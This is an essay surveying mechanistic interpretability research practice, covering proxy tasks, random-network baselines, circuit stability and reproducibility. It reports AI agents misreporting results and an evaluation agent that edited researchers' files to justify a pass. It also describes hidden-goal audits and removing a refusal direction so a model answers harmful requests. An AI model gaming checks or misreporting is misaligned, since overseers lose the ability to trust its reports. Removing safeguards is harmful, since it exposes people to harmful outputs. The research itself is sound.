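Some academics wanted fewer toy problems without wanting more research on safety. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) asks researchers to analyse problems that matter, instead of illustrating a method only on toy problems and hoping that someone else will find a use for it. He also advises the field to diversify away from AI safety, where he couldn't yet point to a success. His example is GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering after an update. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other mechanistic analysis.

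The Sonnet 4.5 audit was later an example much closer to what Potts was looking for, although Lindsey's team used a direction in the model's activations and did not fully explain the mechanism. If his livelihood depended on judging models' risks, Potts would also invest mainly in testing their behaviour, and would fund interpretability as a long-term project for when those tests begin to fail. Someone with these views could avoid safety problems for reasons unrelated to reviewers.

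University researchers have nevertheless studied several safety problems. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) mentions work by Rager and colleagues on finding the topics that a language model has learned to avoid. He also connects deception to a study by Prakash and colleagues of how language models represent characters' beliefs. Lying means trying to give someone a false belief, so researchers who want to detect lies may first need to know how a model represents other people's beliefs. On this view, studying how a model processes a simple, harmless story about characters and objects can be a step towards addressing a safety problem.

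Companies were more closely involved in work on hidden goals and refusal. Samuel Marks, now at Anthropic, led a study in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked other researchers to discover it. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind contributed to a paper showing that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations. When the researchers removed that direction, the model answered harmful requests it would normally refuse. These experiments produced clear results that fit easily into a conference paper, so the format doesn't exclude safety problems.

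A simple task can also be about safety. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm interacted with features related to refusal, which made certain attention heads attend less to the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

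They chose this task because it was easy to trigger and measure, which also made the name task attractive. But they used a commercial model and a behaviour that matters for safety, since a model that quietly gives wrong answers can mislead innocent people. They shared the work as preliminary results, much as they would at a lab meeting. An academic group could run a similar study on an open model.

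No count shows whether work on safety problems grew faster in companies or at universities after 2023. These examples show that some academics worked on safety problems, but not whether reviewers discouraged others from doing so.

### Objections to proxy tasks

Better scores on a proxy task can stop reflecting progress on the goal it stands for. A lie detector might get a perfect score by learning to recognise a model that writes "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans a deception without stating it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Researchers had already had a similar problem when they judged sparse autoencoders by sparsity and reconstruction.

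Google DeepMind acknowledges the danger and advises researchers to look for ways a proxy could fail, test it on different data, and replace it when it no longer matches the goal. Researchers who follow that advice should catch a detector that depends on an explicit confession. The advice is less helpful for problems that will appear only in future models, because nobody can yet compare the proxy with the problem itself.

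The study by Marks and colleagues shows how easily a proxy can become simpler than the problem it stands for. The investigators had a set of documents, a small share of which came from the training that gave the model its hidden goal. Some investigators could therefore succeed with little more than a clever text search. Someone investigating a real model might have no such documents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They then gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the model's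 training data.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, uses the same method to argue that success on a task can crowd out understanding. A researcher can't tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and the model writing the description may add things the activation doesn't contain. The tool could therefore help an investigator without giving a correct account of what happens inside the model. Yogesh also thinks the comparison with simpler methods is unfair to interpretability. Work on a model's internals takes more effort, but under the pragmatic approach it continues only if it beats methods that ignore the internals. Projects that added to researchers' understanding without improving a score would then end early.

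Google DeepMind answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. A researcher can use an explanation to predict what a change to the model will do, and then make the change. Researchers did this in the study of refusal and in the experiments on modular addition, where removing particular frequencies had the predicted effects. This is a good answer for explanations that lead to such predictions, but it doesn't settle which project a team will continue when one improves a safety test and the other only yields correct predictions about a toy model.

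### Should researchers follow their curiosity?

Other critics object to choosing research by its expected use. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or the theory of evolution would change the world, and a plan that required useful results within ten years would probably have excluded their work. Bau, who leads a university laboratory, makes a similar argument using the history of glass. By 1600, craftsmen in Murano, near Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope with Murano glass and showed Venice's senators that they could use it to see distant ships. They doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

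A reader replied that Galileo was not just idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The corrected story still supports research without a practical goal, but it also suggests that curiosity works best when it starts from an important question. Modular addition arguably meets that standard because of its connection to grokking, but the case is harder to make for another variation on the task.

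Google DeepMind's team suggests that researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that can confirm what they found. They can continue exploring after that if they have a good reason. Team members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but agree that there should be some. Even Lindsey, whose work the team presents as a model, prefers to explore freely first and finds objective tasks useful mainly as a final check.

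A two-week limit could itself push people towards quick, tidy projects. A slow case study might show nothing useful by the first check, just as it might not be ready for the next conference deadline. Researchers who leave academia to escape pressure for fast results could face it again in a laboratory with such a limit.

The team expects there to be too much curiosity-driven work because many researchers find it the most appealing kind. This is a simpler explanation for the popularity of basic research than publication pressure. The team has also noticed a bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques among its own members. It offers no measurements, but the history is consistent with its explanation. The people who studied curve detectors and induction heads in 2020 and 2021 chose small, elegant problems even though they were writing for an unusual online journal and a company website.

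## Did academic norms bring better baselines and statistical tests?

Before mechanistic interpretability papers reached the main conferences, academics had published simple tests to detect explanations that look convincing but have little to do with what a network has learned. Later researchers adapted two of these tests to sparse autoencoders and circuits.

### Tests from before 2020

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, depend on what an image classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when no learned weights remained. The plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel,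 changed, so it passed the test.

They also trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. People looking at the maps could easily miss such failures. With some methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several of the network's blocks, because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. Even an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced pictures that looked much like saliency maps.

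Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check depends partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. So failure on one set of images is a weak reason to reject a method altogether.

Probes have a different weakness. A high score may mean that a model's activations contain a property, or only that the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to classify words into 45 parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising which label belongs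 to which word. Hewitt and Liang defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large one learns nonsense labels nearly as well as grammatical ones, so its score is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably help.

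The control could also change a conclusion. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher in the first layer only because a probe can identify the word itself more easily there.

Other NLP researchers soon argued about the details. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which requires less tuning of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, although other experiments suggested that it learned very little by itself. The activations may have made the random labels easy to read. If so, a high score on random labels doesn't always result from the probe's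 own learning.

### Complaints about rediscovered work

The field's founders knew about the problems with saliency maps, but many newcomers knew much less about probing. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, praised a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on controlling language models through their internal representations, but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected this and similar posts, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and in 2024 Tim Davidson described watching mechanistic interpretability researchers "rediscover" curved shapes in activations.

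In the best-documented case, Nanda's 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year instead of the two from 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note that the reading lists in popular tutorials began with papers from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who followed one would not have come across control tasks.

Two members of the older community chose these social media posts, so the posts can't show how common the problem was. The problem also went beyond outsiders ignoring academics. Zou's coauthors included professors at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Many NLP researchers didn't know that a second community had formed on forums, and the ACL's rules on preprints had discouraged some newcomers from submitting.

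Missing controls can make a result wrong. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probes also apply to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One obvious check was to train an SAE on a network that had learned nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Anthropic had already compared a trained single-layer transformer with a random one in its large 2023 SAE study, published on its website. Features from the trained model scored clearly higher for interpretability.

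In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model as released, on the same model before training, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word.

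To score a feature, a language model describes it from texts that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether marked words in new texts also activate it. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores, while those from the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks did worse, which fits Anthropic's result on a one-layer model, but the check was unreliable on larger models.

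Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" scores well because it is easy to describe, but it reveals nothing the model has learned. Random layers can also preserve patterns already in the text.

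Heap and colleagues first called their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The new title makes a narrower claim about the scores, which the evidence supports better. They also point out that sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in models trained on chess games than in random ones.

### The dead salmon and the 144 attention heads

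In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond. That analysis tested a very large number of places separately and did not correct for the number of tests.

A search for important attention heads can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that a researcher tests each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at the 5% level, and that none of them matters for the task. The expected number of false positives is

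$$144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$$

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{144}$, or more than 99.9%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each head would then need a p-value below $0.05/144$, or about 0.00035, and the chance of any false positive would be at most 5%. The stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss a head with a weak but real effect.

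Wang and colleagues chose their heads by following the largest effects, not by using such a test, and then ran separate experiments on what the heads did. The estimate of seven false positives therefore doesn't apply to their 26 heads. It applies when a researcher tests every head and reports whichever ones pass the threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), from a laboratory in Grenoble, recreates the dead salmon result with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, some parts of the random network appeared to track whether a film review was positive. A correction would remove these false positives. It wouldn't help when a probe on a random network predicts the answer well above chance, because that effect is real, even though it has nothing to do with training.

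The paper therefore proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, a trained model that beats all of them gets $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048. The random networks need no training, so the test is practical even for fairly large models.

The researchers trained probes on BERT and on 100 random versions of it. The probe for the tone of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the trained BERT was not significantly better than the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better only at the middle layers. Layers without a significant difference may still contain the information. A word such as "awful" indicates a review's tone, and random layers still pass on much of what identifies the word.

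A third experiment tested how much a model's layers add to its initial representations of words. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Using only the initial representations, they scored about 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Random layers lowered the score to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers had therefore added some geographic information to the word representations, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

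### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Researchers can also use random comparisons to test a circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random text, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- *Independence.* With the circuit removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
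- *Minimality.* Every connection in the circuit should matter. To estimate what an unimportant connection looks like, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how little changed when they removed a connection from one. They applied the Bonferroni correction because they tested many connections.

They tested six circuits. The two from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The circuit for induction, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality, and the one for documenting Python functions passed only minimality. The circuits for the name task and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small failed all three.

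Both circuits still matched GPT-2 small much more closely than chance, beating random circuits that contained 90% of the model. But they also included many unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the name-task circuit, and about half from the Greater-Than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

Wang and colleagues' searches had already shown that parts of the model outside their circuit were doing the task, so the failure on independence would not have surprised them. They had also checked for unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues replaced these searches with standard tests that anyone can run on another circuit, and released software to run them.

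A pass is harder to interpret than a failure because, in the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes when the test finds no evidence against it, which can also happen when the test is too weak to detect a problem. Shi and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure how often this happens. The two language-model circuits that passed any test came from toy transformers, so the results can't show whether any circuit in a large model would pass.

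### How much does a circuit vary?

These tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) examined whether repeating the search would produce the same circuit. They used edge attribution patching and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were the name task, Greater-Than, and matching verbs to singular or plural nouns.

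They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats, and used each to search for a circuit. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. When they instead generated new examples or paraphrased the texts, the overlap was about 0.8.

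Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect varied between sentences even when measured with exact patching, with a standard deviation of about half the average. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Averaging over 100 sentences would reduce an error of that size to about a tenth of the average, which is fine for a strong connection, but a weak one near the cut-off could still be included in the circuit in one run and left out in the next.

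Changing the settings had larger effects. On Greater-Than, two combinations of settings produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama. The circuits had an overlap of 0.086, or three shared connections. Yet each gave a different answer from the full model on only about 20% of the texts, so a researcher who had tried one combination would have had no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

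On the name task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, but the circuits there were tiny and their answers differed from the model's on about 69% of the texts. Instability is less worrying when the circuits don't work. Méloux and colleagues also counted every connection equally, so they could have missed a strong, stable core among weak connections that kept changing.

They recommend that researchers report the overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. More data would reduce the random error, but it might not lead to a single circuit. Because GPT-2 small has backup heads, several explanations of how it does a task may fit the same experiments. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them or designing new experiments that could distinguish between them.

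### Stronger baselines for SAE probes

A method can reveal something real about a trained network and still be less useful than an older one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that read SAE features. The 113 datasets covered tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. The comparison focused on conditions in which SAEs might help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

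They tested whether SAEs would help an engineer who already had ordinary probes. For each dataset, they chose the best of five ordinary methods using one set of examples and measured its performance on another. They then repeated this with SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average performance on the test examples fell slightly. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement in the harder conditions either.

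A feature for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why their own result differed. Anthropic had used a single dataset and taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last word. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets using the last word, and on 19.6% using the highest value. But the ordinary probes still used only the last word, so Kantamneni and colleagues built a version that could use the whole text, and the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.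 Anthropic's baseline had also used the whole text, but in a way that suits SAE features much better than raw activations.

They nearly made similar mistakes themselves. One SAE feature seemed to recognise AI-written text because it responded to punctuation, and the AI-written samples more often ended in a full stop. Exposing this flaw in the dataset looked at first like an advantage of SAEs, but an ordinary probe revealed it too. SAEs had one modest success. On sentences that a well-known grammar dataset had probably mislabelled, a single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe.

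The study tested only probing, and SAEs may be better at other things. Its results agree with those of AxBench.

### Academic training or failed applications?

University researchers ran most of the tests that use random networks or measure variation. Heap and colleagues worked at Bristol, Méloux and colleagues worked in Grenoble, and most of Shi's coauthors were at Columbia, including the statistician David Blei. Their training is a more direct explanation for these tests than pressure from reviewers, since people who routinely use permutation tests and resampling would naturally try them on circuits.

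However, companies and forums produced strict tests too. Adebayo did his work on saliency maps during a residency at Google, and Anthropic compared trained and random networks in work that was not a conference paper. One of Shi's coauthors, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the nonprofit FAR AI, had earlier helped to develop *causal scrubbing*, which appeared on the Alignment Forum in 2022. In this method, researchers replace activations with others that should be interchangeable if their explanation is right, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Some forum researchers were therefore demanding strict tests before they began submitting papers regularly.

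The SAE probing study is even harder to assign to one side. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and did the work through the MATS mentoring programme, with Nanda of Google DeepMind as the main senior author. Another coauthor, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had led the work on two improved designs, the gated and JumpReLU SAEs, before he helped to show that SAEs rarely beat ordinary probes.

Disappointment with SAEs in practical applications probably explains this study better than academic norms do. Kantamneni and colleagues began by observing that there were many papers on SAEs but few cases where SAEs had helped with a practical task. Google DeepMind's negative results in March 2025 came from similar doubts. A team that wants to use a tool has a strong reason to compare it with a simpler one, whether or not a reviewer asks.

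But practical tests don't catch every error. Anthropic's SAE probes looked like a success until somebody built a better baseline, and a detector that relies on punctuation can do well on a test set where punctuation also predicts the label. The random-network and resampling studies were also done without a failed product to prompt them. Stronger baselines seem to have come mostly from concern about usefulness, and null comparisons and measures of uncertainty mostly from academic training, although a handful of studies can't establish this firmly.

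It is less clear whether publishing itself helped. A paper showing that a popular score can't distinguish a trained network from a random one is surprising, so a system that rewards novelty may reward such criticism. Publishing could also help if reviewers made authors add controls to ordinary papers, but none of these studies measured how often that happens. Someone could measure it by counting requests for random baselines or error estimates in ICLR's public reviews and checking whether authors then added them.

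Researchers have adopted the tests unevenly, and have gone furthest in probing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes control probes in the style of Hewitt and Liang, which never scored above the level expected from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a model's written reasoning. Its probes predicted whether copying an activation from a point in the reasoning would let the model solve a task directly. Copying works more often from early points, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore built controls by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

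Baselines and statistical tests are less established in circuit research. Méloux and colleagues report that researchers seldom give error estimates or check how stable their circuits are. Barez and colleagues include sections on control tasks and probing standards in their November 2026 survey, and they mark which of the main works they cite were formally published. They still describe the field's standards as evolving, and cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

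## Does peer review make results reproducible?

Reviewers seldom run a paper's code, and doing so would show them only whether they get the same numbers. In mechanistic interpretability, two teams can train the same kind of network, get much the same numbers and explain them differently. This happened with a task called group composition, and ICML accepted papers presenting the two explanations a year apart.

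### Two explanations of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements the group $S_5$, and combining two of them is called composition. The network receives two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and must predict the result, $ab$. Modular addition is a simpler task of the same kind that combines turns of a clock hand instead of rearrangements.

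Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the explanation of modular addition to other groups. Mathematicians can assign each rearrangement $g$ a matrix $\rho(g)$, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying matrices mirrors composition: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. Such an assignment is a *representation*. Chughtai and his coauthors concluded that the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

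$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

$c^{-1}$ is the rearrangement that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because $c^{-1}$ then undoes $ab$.

Their evidence looked strong. In their main $S_5$ network, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The same two representations accounted for all of the input weights, and they could recover the matrices for $ab$ from the hidden layer almost exactly. When they deleted the part of the activations that held the larger of the two matrices, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. They found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups.

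Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied this set-up and trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on the six-card version. They noticed that the inputs to single neurons took only a few distinct values. In simplified form, one neuron checks whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves that card. The second contributes the opposite of the number for the place whose card it moves to place 5. The sum is zero exactly when the card from place 1 reaches place 5. For example, if the first rearrangement moves the card to place 2 (contributing 2) and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 5 (contributing −2), the sum is zero.

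All the rearrangements that send a given card to a given place form a *coset*. Checking membership in 25 of these cosets, one for each card and place, is enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements. Stander and colleagues also found neurons for other kinds of coset. A network that uses these checks can work without multiplying matrices, and they found no sign of matrix multiplication in their network except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a rearrangement is odd or even.

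Much of the evidence that the network multiplies matrices fits this account equally well. The trace of the larger matrix equals the number of cards that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. When the rearrangement is $ab$ followed by the undoing of $c$, the cards left in place are those that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching cards therefore give the same scores, apart from a constant. For example, an answer that is wrong by one swap matches on three cards instead of five, so both networks score it two points below the correct answer.

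Stander and colleagues therefore ran experiments to test their own account. When they flipped the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to zero. When they flipped both, it stayed at 100%, as it should if the neurons depend on numbers cancelling out. Each neuron normally outputs zero when its sum is negative, so a negative sum looks the same as a perfect match. When they made the neurons output the sum's absolute value instead, the loss fell sharply, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

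### How a third group reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the Wu behind AxBench) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each earlier group had described part of the mechanism. Each rearrangement of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its four corners onto one another. A matrix can describe this motion, and so can a list of where each corner goes. The networks had learned sets of points like these corners. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed the matrices, while Stander and colleagues had noticed where the corners went.

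The new account also explains why networks learned one representation of $S_5$ much more often than another with matrices of the same size, a puzzle from the original paper. Wu and colleagues found that the smallest suitable set of points has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. Since the network needs a neuron for every pair of points, the common one takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

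To compare the explanations, they turned each one into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make this faster than trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation perfectly, then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from it. Suppose that, for one pair of inputs, the idealised network scores the right answer 5 points above the next best. If the differences can shrink that lead by at most 3 points, the real network must get that pair right too.

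Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The program based on their own explanation took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of them, many of which turned out not to fit the explanation. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. This is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it seems, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a program and may have made overly pessimistic assumptions.

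They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. Those experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence that it was right.

### Did the reviewers miss something?

It would be unfair to expect reviewers to have found the coset explanation, since Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to understand why their conclusions differed from the earlier ones, even with the original code. But reviewers could have pointed out that both papers claimed too much. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the networks' circuits, and Stander and colleagues that they had "completely" reverse engineered theirs. Chughtai and colleagues had worked out how the neurons multiply only for the simplest representation, where each matrix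 is a single number. A reviewer could have asked how the neurons multiply larger matrices, the step that Stander and colleagues later disputed.

The rest of the story is a fairly good example of researchers correcting their field's literature, which took 20 months, from February 2023 to October 2024. Chughtai discussed the work with his critics, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Publication rewards probably helped, because each new team offered a new algorithm as well as a criticism. Much of the work also took place outside universities. Stander was at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and three of the four people who reconciled the accounts were independent researchers, supported by grants and the MATS programme.

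This result was unusually easy to check because the networks had only 128 hidden neurons and the researchers could test every possible input. A wrong explanation of a large language model could go unnoticed for much longer, especially since repeating a search for a circuit often produces a different circuit.

### What happens when someone runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that evaluates interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the report. Its checklist includes whether the code runs, whether a fresh attempt gives results within 5% of the original, and whether the conclusions match the evidence. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 research outputs and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them.

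That figure is weak evidence about peer-reviewed research because AI agents produced 20 of the 30 outputs, half of them by trying to replicate known results and half by investigating open questions. One agent concluded that its results strongly supported a circuit for the name task, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without disclosing this.

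The other ten outputs were human-written repositories of code and data that accompany papers. They passed 78.9% of the checks on average, slightly more than the agents' outputs (75.0% for replications and 75.7% for open questions). The largest reported difference was that six of the ten human repositories included suitable error bars or statistical tests for their main results, while none of the agents' outputs did.

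Even with a pass rate of 79%, almost every project can fail at least one check. If a project has a 78.9% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, its chance of passing them all is $0.789^{10}$, or about 9%. The checks aren't really independent, and the 78.9% covers the whole checklist, not just reproducibility. Still, a headline of "over 90%" doesn't necessarily mean that most of the results were wrong.

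Some of the failures in human repositories were serious. The repository for a paper about removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of the reported analyses. Other failures were trivial to fix. A notebook in the repository for Prakash and colleagues' study of how a model tracks characters' beliefs would not open because of an unclosed bracket. Repetitive code also counted as a failure, although it doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result, and the system agreed with human judges on this item only 30 to 40% of the time.

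The human judges found 87 failures across the 30 outputs. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 more that the judges had missed. All three judges co-wrote the paper, and each output had only one judge, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Bai and colleagues also ran the system three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 2% of the time, a flawless project with ten items would have a 45% chance of at least one failure over the three runs ($1 - 0.98^{30}$). The system also made the opposite mistake in early tests, when it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass.

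A version of the system that read only the final report agreed with the judges about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full system. This supports running the code, but it doesn't show that human reviewers are too lenient, because the system's usual mistake without the code was to fail too many items.

The study also cannot show whether peer review helps. Its ten human repositories came from conference papers, a workshop paper and preprints, but Bai and colleagues did not compare these groups. Research that skips review can also hold up in part. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to replicate Anthropic's main sparse autoencoder results on Llama 3.1, an open model. They could extract features and use them to steer the model, but concluded that the larger claims about understanding and controlling models called for major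 caution.

Conferences would struggle to check every submission by hand. Bai and colleagues' judges spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human repository. NeurIPS submissions grew from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025. At the judges' pace, checking each 2025 submission once would take about 72,000 hours. Checking only the accepted quarter would take about 18,000 hours, which is less daunting for a conference with thousands of reviewers. These estimates exclude the cost of computing. MechEvalAgent took about an hour for each human repository.

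### Ways to check more papers

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes that review continue after publication. On a shared platform, researchers would post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticisms that don't amount to a paper, and link them to the claims they affect. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depended on it. Advice that proved useful would gradually become guidelines for auditors. Much of this discussion already takes place online, but it is scattered and easy to lose.

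Lan and colleagues open with the dispute over group composition and attribute the contradiction to inconsistent methods, but all three teams used the same task and nearly identical networks, and disagreed about what the evidence meant. The proposed platform could have put Stander and colleagues' objections next to the original paper, where readers would have seen them sooner. Guidelines would have helped less, because Lan and colleagues recommend causal interventions as a safeguard and both of the original teams had used them. They do warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. Their proposal also depends on people taking part, and the platform has no users yet.

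Second Look Research took a more direct approach by recruiting people to replicate AI safety papers. It grew out of a post, *zroe1's Shortform*, in which Zephaniah Roe complained that several well-received AI safety papers were hard to replicate. Roe described one, popular on LessWrong, as "mostly false" and said its good statistics depended on a very specific evaluation. Roe didn't name the paper, so readers couldn't check this, but if Roe is right, approval on a forum doesn't guarantee that a result is reliable either. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could test a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could test most of the important papers for about $200,000 a year. One reader replied that they would probably donate at least $100,000 to such an organisation.

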